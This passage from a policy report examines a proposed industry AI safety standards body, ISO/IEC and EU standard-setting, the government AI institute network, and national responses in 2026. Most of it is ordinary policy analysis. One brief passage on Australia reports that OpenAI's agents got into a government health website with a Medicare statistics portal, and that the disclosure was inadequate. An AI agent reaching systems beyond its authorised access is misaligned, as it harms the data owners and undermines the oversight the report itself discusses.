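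The vote does not show how much WAPI's national origin mattered, because its rival was also more open and already well established in the market. But the winning text came from an organisation incorporated in New York, so ISO's members do not seem to reject a standard just because it comes from an American body. SAFA's secret test questions would be a bigger problem, because they would raise the same objection as WAPI's undisclosed algorithm.

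A company's text can succeed even after an initial rejection. ISO/IEC 29500, based on the file formats of Microsoft Office, failed its fast-track vote in September 2007. After a meeting on the comments, countries had 30 days to change their votes. The text then passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against, according to Quality Digest. Under the new rules, a text that fails the vote can continue only through ordinary development, and only if its sponsor asked for that option at the start.

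### What SC 42 has written

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and covers how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, make particular people responsible for it, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It must also keep records, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside certifier can check that it does all this.

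The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. It contains no tests for deception or for help with biological weapons, and each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. Two laboratories could therefore both be certified even if one had released a model that the other would have considered too dangerous.

Some of the committee's newer projects are closer to SAFA's planned work. ISO's list from mid-2026 includes guidance on the risks of generative AI, a specification for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and a standard for what incident reports should contain. The last two were at an early stage. No title on the list mentions frontier models, though a general standard could apply to them.

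Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001 but had adopted few other international AI standards. One reason was that consortia and government institutes publish so many overlapping documents that companies don't know which to follow. SAFA would add to the overlap unless it agreed with these organisations on which documents each would write.

Eswatini, a country of about 1.2 million people in southern Africa, is an early example of acceptance. On 27 October 2026, its national standards authority and a partner, AICE Africa, launched a centre for AI safety and standards. According to allAfrica, the centre plans to use ISO/IEC 42001 and the committee's guidance on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894. It has also proposed a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages and local conditions.

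AICE Africa's chief executive said he wanted the continent to rely less on foreign institutions to evaluate AI. Eswatini would so do its own testing, but against standards written largely by others. It is only exploring certification, which would first need reliable test methods and qualified staff. The plan suggests that a small country finds ISO's standards useful, but it is weaker evidence that the country can apply them.

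### Europe's late standards and its code

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, fell far behind. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave the most overdue drafts to a small group of experts and decided to publish standards after one successful vote instead of two.

This was still too slow for the Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

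The EU could not rely entirely on ISO's work. Roberts and Ziosi report that some ISO/IEC standards will become European standards, but others did not meet the AI Act's requirements. A SAFA standard approved by ISO could still fail to meet those requirements.

For general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, the EU used a faster method. The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead drafting of a Code of Practice. They included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, of Roberts and Ziosi. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could comment. The experts started in autumn 2024 and published the code in July 2025, about two months late.

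The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Their developers must assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, report serious incidents and, in most cases, involve outside evaluators. They set their own acceptable level of risk but must justify it to the AI Office.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, as did Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it meets its legal duties. SAFA's three founders have therefore already accepted rules that a foreign public authority commissioned. They could offer SAFA's test results as evidence that they follow the code, and the AI Office could judge each result without endorsing SAFA.

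The code also weakens the argument that only an industry body can write rules quickly. But writing it did not require agreement on exact tests or pass marks, which would have taken longer.

Hennessy and Mügge distinguish between organisations to which the Commission grants authority and those whose existing authority it enlists. The Commission has granted authority to CEN and CENELEC but could at most enlist SAFA, so it would probably have fewer ways to correct SAFA's work than theirs.

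### The network of government institutes

Government institutes have the technical staff that many national standards organisations lack. Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes after a summit in November 2023, and other countries followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) expected the institutes to work through existing standards bodies, where their expertise and money could improve and speed up the writing of standards.

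The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results considerably. In a second exercise, covering ten languages, testers found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and that AI systems used to grade the answers made enough mistakes to need human checks. A third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

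A SAFA standard would have to specify details such as the number of attempts a model gets. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so they provide little evidence about whether an American company would give foreign governments access to an unreleased model.

Kristina Fort, who proposed in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the institutes help write standards, rated the three groups of countries that might do it:

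| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

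The ratings are Fort's own judgements. The proposal allowed all three groups to work at once, and the first could draft a standard and pass it to SC 42. This would combine the institutes' speed with the wider committee's legitimacy.

The network has since focused on comparing test methods and has not become a standards organisation. Fort had warned that most institutes would need broader mandates and more staff for that role, and the American centre's small budget makes that unlikely. China was not a founding member. None of the institutes appeared on SC 42's list of liaisons in mid-2026, though they can advise their countries' delegations.

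### Handing an American draft to ISO and IEC

SAFA could try dividing the work the same way, by drafting a standard quickly and letting the members of ISO and IEC vote on it. A method for testing deception would be a reasonable candidate, since the adoption process is meant to fill gaps in a committee's work.

SAFA's quarterly revisions would be too frequent for the adoption process. If ANSI proposed a SAFA standard on 1 January, the two ballots would end in late April at the earliest, after SAFA had replaced the text on 1 April. Each revision would then have to be adopted again. SAFA would have to separate the parts that seldom changed, such as how to run and score a test, from the questions and thresholds it revised often.

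ISO has a partial model for this. Some of its standards set out how to assign identification codes, and an appointed organisation assigns them, charging no more than it needs to cover its costs. A similar arrangement could let SAFA or a group of institutes maintain the test questions. But ISO/IEC acknowledge that such an appointment creates a practical monopoly, so other countries would have good reason to object if SAFA were appointed.

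The adoption process also leaves little room for compromise. If a text passes the vote but the comments show it needs immediate technical changes, ISO and IEC must either stop the adoption or send the text through ordinary development. Other countries would in effect have to accept or reject SAFA's draft as written. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the older shortcuts increased the risk of corporate capture because they involved less scrutiny. The new process seems open to the same criticism.

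SAFA could reduce that risk by involving other countries before it submitted anything. Foreign institutes could run a draft test on the same model and publish how far their results differed. In ordinary development, time spent on such comparisons between laboratories does not count towards the 36-month limit. SAFA's founders would also need to learn how the traditional standards bodies work. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI, among others, had been largely absent from them.

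Even if ISO adopted a SAFA standard, other countries would gain control only over the international version. SAFA would keep the copyright in its original and could go on changing it. If the United States later required developers to pass SAFA's latest test, meeting the ISO standard might not be enough.

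## How governments have responded to American-led AI standards

Even if ISO's members adopted an American AI test, the US government could decide whether they had access to the models the test covered. The US government made such a decision in June 2026, a few weeks before Hassabis published his proposal. Other governments have since taken positions on who should oversee AI, but few seem to have commented publicly on the plan for an industry standards body. SAFA had published no rules by early December, so these governments had none to accept or reject.

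### The June order and the withdrawn models

In June President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, the same period Hassabis later proposed. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), called the result a licensing system in practice.

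The fullest public record of a foreign reaction to the withdrawal comes from the Netherlands. On 16 June two members of its parliament tabled a motion, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026), arguing that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions. They wanted the government to lead a European effort to develop frontier models.

On 31 August, the Dutch government answered written questions about the withdrawal. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (Aerdts, 2026), the state secretary confirmed that the government had received no warning, and that Europeans had lost access to the models through a domestic American decision they had no say in and could not appeal. Everyone else lost access too, including Americans. Aerdts said that Europe had no model as good as Fable or Mythos, but thought the damage to Dutch business would be limited because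 the restrictions had ended and companies could use other models. A similar decision in future might do more harm.

The Commerce Department's power to cut off foreign access to AI models gives other governments a practical reason to hesitate before relying on an American standards body. Suppose the Dutch health regulator let hospitals use any model that had passed SAFA's tests. The department could still take an approved model away overnight. Repeating the tests would make SAFA's results easier to trust, but the regulator's own experts would need access to the model to do so, and the department could cut that off too.

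A standards body might make such orders less common. If officials could read a credible test result, they would have less reason to act on their own suspicions, and a developer that had passed could challenge an order more easily. But The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its own testing framework. Other countries could therefore face both SAFA's published standard and an unpublished one that American officials use.

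The Dutch continued to cooperate with the United States. That summer they joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI, which the government expected to make Dutch supply chains more resilient (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). A new international AI strategy went to parliament on 3 July (Government of the Netherlands, *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition*, 2026). According to NL Digital Government, it aims both to reduce dependence on other countries and to strengthen international standards. The government also limited what it would spend on independence. When asked to help pay for European "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, it replied that the market should finance them entirely.

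### The September call and the American refusal

On 1 September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, launched the Carolina Principles at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. In response, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, argued that the European and American systems differ little in practice, because Europe regulates in advance while America gets similar protections from state laws and court cases (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

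Her argument works better for consumer protection than for frontier models. A court can make a company pay for harm it has already done, but a test before release is meant to prevent the harm. The Commission did not wait for the United States to agree, and sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers on the day Kratsios launched the principles. The requests were mostly about safety and copyright.

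Three weeks later, on the eve of the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards, report serious incidents to one another, and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

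Leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, signed on the first day, as did the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

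Despite their different institutions, the signatories agree with Hassabis on some points. He also wanted tests before release, and wanted them to become compulsory. The leaders welcomed "recently launched initiatives" to manage the risks, without naming any. They may have had the standards body in mind, since OpenAI had confirmed talks about it six days earlier, but the phrase is too vague to count as support.

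They differ from him over who would set the standards. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Altman had used the same model for the forum he wanted the United States to lead. The agency's members are states, but their influence is unequal because its 35-member board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agency built the same way would probably give the United States and China permanent places, while Kenya would have to win election to one, though it would still have more say than under SAFA's plan.

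Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He had dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes" the week before, according to The Straits Times. An international institution could write standards without the United States, but it would have trouble verifying anything about models whose developers and computers are mostly American.

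Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had also talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed that Canada was working with partners on regulation. But when asked about Canadian leadership, he cited domestic laws and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

Singapore came closest to commenting on the companies' own plans. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the September statement. The same day, its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, called it "encouraging" that an OpenAI article on safety standards had highlighted Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. She was welcoming recognition of Singapore's work and did not promise to accept an American standard. Still, a small country with good testers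 may gain influence faster by supplying methods to an industry body than by waiting for a new UN institution.

### The Paris call

France had made AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency. On 12 June, the day Anthropic had to withdraw its models, Carney and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to "ensure robust coordination on AI safety" at the coming summit in Évian, according to a readout from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies there on 17 June. But the first joint text to include commitments from the companies came from a different group of countries five months later.

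On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, according to a list from the Canadian prime minister's office in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

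France was the only one of the six governments that had not already signed the September statement. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not on the Canadian list. Global News counted Japan as an endorser in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, but the Canadian list is better evidence. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attended, while the EU had no official representative, as Al Bayan reported in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Two of SAFA's three founders had therefore made commitments to foreign governments that the third had not.

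The most detailed account of those commitments is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a French government communiqué. The signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, using the work of the international network of government institutes. They will focus on cyberattacks, on biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, and on loss of human control. They will put non-sensitive results in a public repository in a standard format, which would let people compare models.

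Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, to disclose known risks, and to build in ways to shut the models down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. An American standards body could not do either for another country, because only that country's government can change its law.

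Much of the rest, such as rules for reporting incidents, overlaps with SAFA's reported functions. The two efforts could still be compatible. If the Paris signatories agreed on a format for test results and SAFA's tests produced results in that format, governments would influence what the companies had to measure. SAFA and the signatories would be more likely to disagree about who counts as a qualified expert, because SAFA expects to accredit auditors and the signatories may want to choose their own.

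The call is voluntary. The communiqué has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Macron was more optimistic, writing in a post reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) that he had secured commitments from everyone. However, three of the nine governments whose leaders took part did not sign the text, which suggests a smaller achievement.

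### Britain, Japan, South Korea and India

Britain has signed neither joint text. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to Stanciuc. At the Paris meeting he offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute and repeated his plan to make AI a leading topic at the G20. If Britain hopes to mediate between the United States and the signatories, it has some reason not to sign beforehand, though Burnham does not seem to have given this explanation.

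Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers signed a non-binding statement of intent, which the Cabinet Office published as *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They plan to share methods for testing AI and to make international rules more "complementary and interoperable". The phrase implies separate rules that work together, which would suit a country that wants to keep its own testing institute.

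Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a similar position in Paris. She supported closer exchanges on assessing risk and pointed to the work of Japan's institute, but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. On those terms, Japan could use an American test without accepting an American decision about what result is good enough.

South Korea and India signed neither text. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so the country could fit foreign tests into its own law. India's guidelines, published in November 2025, relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, which is closer to the American position than to the Norwegian one. Not signing does not show what either country thinks of SAFA. A government may stay out of a joint statement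 because it dislikes the proposed UN institution, wants good relations with Washington, or had too little time to consider the text.

### Australia's mandatory standards

Australia has gone further than the other signatories of the September statement by announcing a law and a regulator specifically for frontier AI. It did so partly because OpenAI's agents got into a government health website that included a portal for Medicare statistics. The government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate, and accepted all 18 recommendations made by a review.

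On 10 November the government published those recommendations and announced that it would legislate mandatory standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. The law firm Piper Alderman lists six duties in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, quickly notify the government of incidents, publish their safety frameworks, and keep up with changes in the standards. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would give it technical advice.

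The government has not decided which companies the law would cover, what an independent evaluation must include, which incidents companies must report, or when the duties would begin. It has also not said whether it could punish a company based on what it reported. A parliamentary committee had recommended limits on using reports this way, to encourage companies to report early. American nuclear operators make a similar argument for keeping their reports confidential.

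A foreign standard would be most useful to Australia in filling these gaps. The government evidently does not plan to write every standard itself, since it expects the institute to follow global standards as they evolve. The regulator could require companies to report incidents in SAFA's format, or let a SAFA-accredited auditor do the independent evaluation, while keeping the power to impose penalties. But an auditor hired by the developer would be a poor choice after an incident in which the government thought the developer had disclosed too little.

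The plan also conflicts with the Carolina Principles, which oppose new regulators of this kind. An American official might present SAFA as a reason for Australia not to create one. If Australia agreed, it would lack the staff to check the quality of SAFA's work.

### China's alternative

China had already proposed a body that any country could join. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. Unlike SAFA's plan, the proposal gives other states membership. Members would not necessarily control the organisation, however, because the host of a new body can gain influence through its staff, its money and the choice of its first projects.

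A useful test for Western governments is whether they would accept a Chinese body built like SAFA. If three large Chinese developers founded one in Beijing, paid its costs, chose its board and kept its test questions secret, Germany would almost certainly refuse to rely on its passes. Some of Germany's reasons would be specific to China. In *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), the Dutch think tank Clingendael notes that Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and that the state uses data for social control. Germany is also a military ally of the United States and has more confidence in American courts than in Chinese ones.

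Its other reasons would apply to both bodies. Germany would have no vote in either, could not see the tests, and could not stop the host government from interfering. An ally may deserve more patience, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models makes it harder to argue that only China would use its power over AI companies without consulting anyone. Countries allied with neither power have less reason to treat the two bodies differently. In Pew's survey, more respondents distrusted each power than trusted it.

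Western states would probably be more willing to use a text that Chinese engineers had drafted. They already adopt ISO standards from Chinese-led committees, because their own experts can read the drafts, propose changes and vote. A SAFA document that went through the same process would raise fewer objections than a SAFA certificate.

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly. The Jakarta Post reported that their officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns shortly before a leaders' summit in September, and Axios reported afterwards that the two governments had announced one. Trump therefore does not object to every international arrangement, though he has refused one in which many countries would set rules for American companies. The two largest AI powers may settle some questions before other governments can take part.

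### The cartel charge and the case for American leadership

OpenAI and Altman want the United States to lead because most of the leading laboratories are there. In its answers, the Dutch government acknowledged that Europe had no equivalent models, which supports part of their case. An American body could examine the models before release, with help from the people who built them. A UN institution would have to negotiate for that access with a government that doesn't want the institution to exist. If dangerous models may appear within a year or two, a country might reasonably accept an imperfect American test rather than wait for a better international one.

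The sharpest public criticism came from Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere, which builds AI for banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. He set out his charge of a "cartel" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September. He asked whether a few dominant companies in Silicon Valley should write the safety rules for the world and decide how fast the technology advances.

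Gomez based the comparison on two cases. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit rating agencies for its rules on how much capital firms must hold, but published no criteria for others to qualify. The agencies also took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. According to Gomez, there were still only three recognised agencies 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were so complex and so important to safety that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

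The second case resembles the antitrust waiver Amodei requested, because in both, companies offer safety as a reason to relax competition law. The first is a less exact match because rating agencies sold their opinions to borrowers, whereas SAFA's founders would run the organisation that judged their own products, which is a more direct conflict of interest. Publishing entry criteria would not have stopped borrowers from shopping for generous ratings, and having more agencies might have made this shopping easier.

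Two days later, Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions should come from governments and the public, in consultation with industry, and that countries should coordinate them globally. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he also praised Trump's opposition to self-regulation. These positions were hard to reconcile even then, because Trump did not want new government rules or global coordination. By the end of the month, Trump had signed the White House accord, under which the companies monitor themselves.

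On the day of Gomez's speech, Altman told a conference in San Francisco that it was "great for our industry" to coordinate so that it had enough time to develop AI safely, according to CNA. He added that people become frightened when they suspect that some companies will not do the right thing. This is a fair response to the complaint that companies are working together, since a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. But it does not address Gomez's question about who should write the rules. Hassabis offers a better answer in his essay, with a majority of independent directors and an exemption for less capable models, but SAFA's founders have not said whether they will adopt either.

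Cohere has its own interest in the matter because it competes with the three founders and sells itself partly as a supplier that does not depend on Silicon Valley. Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company before the autumn budget, so the Canadian government now shares that interest. According to Global News, he told reporters that Canada would build its own AI and not leave the technology's future to strangers it did not trust. If SAFA's tests made it harder for Cohere to sell abroad, Canada would be judging them as both a regulator and an investor. Other countries should therefore give less weight to a Canadian refusal, as they should to American enthusiasm.

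In November Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Once several governments had helped set the terms, it was evidently willing to work with the companies it had called a cartel.

### A common test, a vote or a national regulator

Official acts in 2026 broadly show that many governments want to share tests, fewer have asked for an international institution, and most are also keeping or building their own powers.

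| Government | Common testing | International institution | Own rules or capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway | Signed both calls | Launched the September statement | Norway plans to share test methods with Britain |
| Canada | Signed both calls | Signed in September and discussed a separate board | Money for Cohere and for Bengio's research |
| Netherlands | Signed both calls | Signed in September | Wants more European AI capacity, with private money for the largest computing centres |
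| European Commission | Signed in September | Signed in September | The AI Act |
| Australia | Signed in September | Signed in September | Planned law and regulator |
| Singapore | Signed in September | Signed in September | Its AI Safety Institute |
| France | Launched the Paris call | Did not sign in September | Working with Germany and the Commission on a European frontier developer |
| Britain | Joined the Paris talks without signing | Wants a global agreement through the G20 | Its AI Security Institute |
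| Japan | Joined the Paris talks without signing | Did not sign in September | Its own institute |
| China | Signed neither call | Proposed its own organisation | Its own AI rules |

The last column is the most reliable guide to what governments want, because signing a statement takes little money or effort. The September signatories promised only to explore an institution, and nobody has yet said how its members would vote or who would pay for it. Australia will have to spend money and political effort to pass a law, and Canada has put $1.6 billion into a company.

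None of these governments has offered to let an American body decide for it which models are safe. Their plans leave more room for using American test methods and incident forms under their own laws. The planned European frontier developer could eventually make it harder to persuade European governments to adopt them. Aerdts described the developer as a new public-private organisation that would build advanced models, and said the Netherlands had expressed conditional interest in taking part. If it succeeds, European governments will have a competitor of their own to protect when they judge an American test, and engineers who understand frontier models well enough to check the test.
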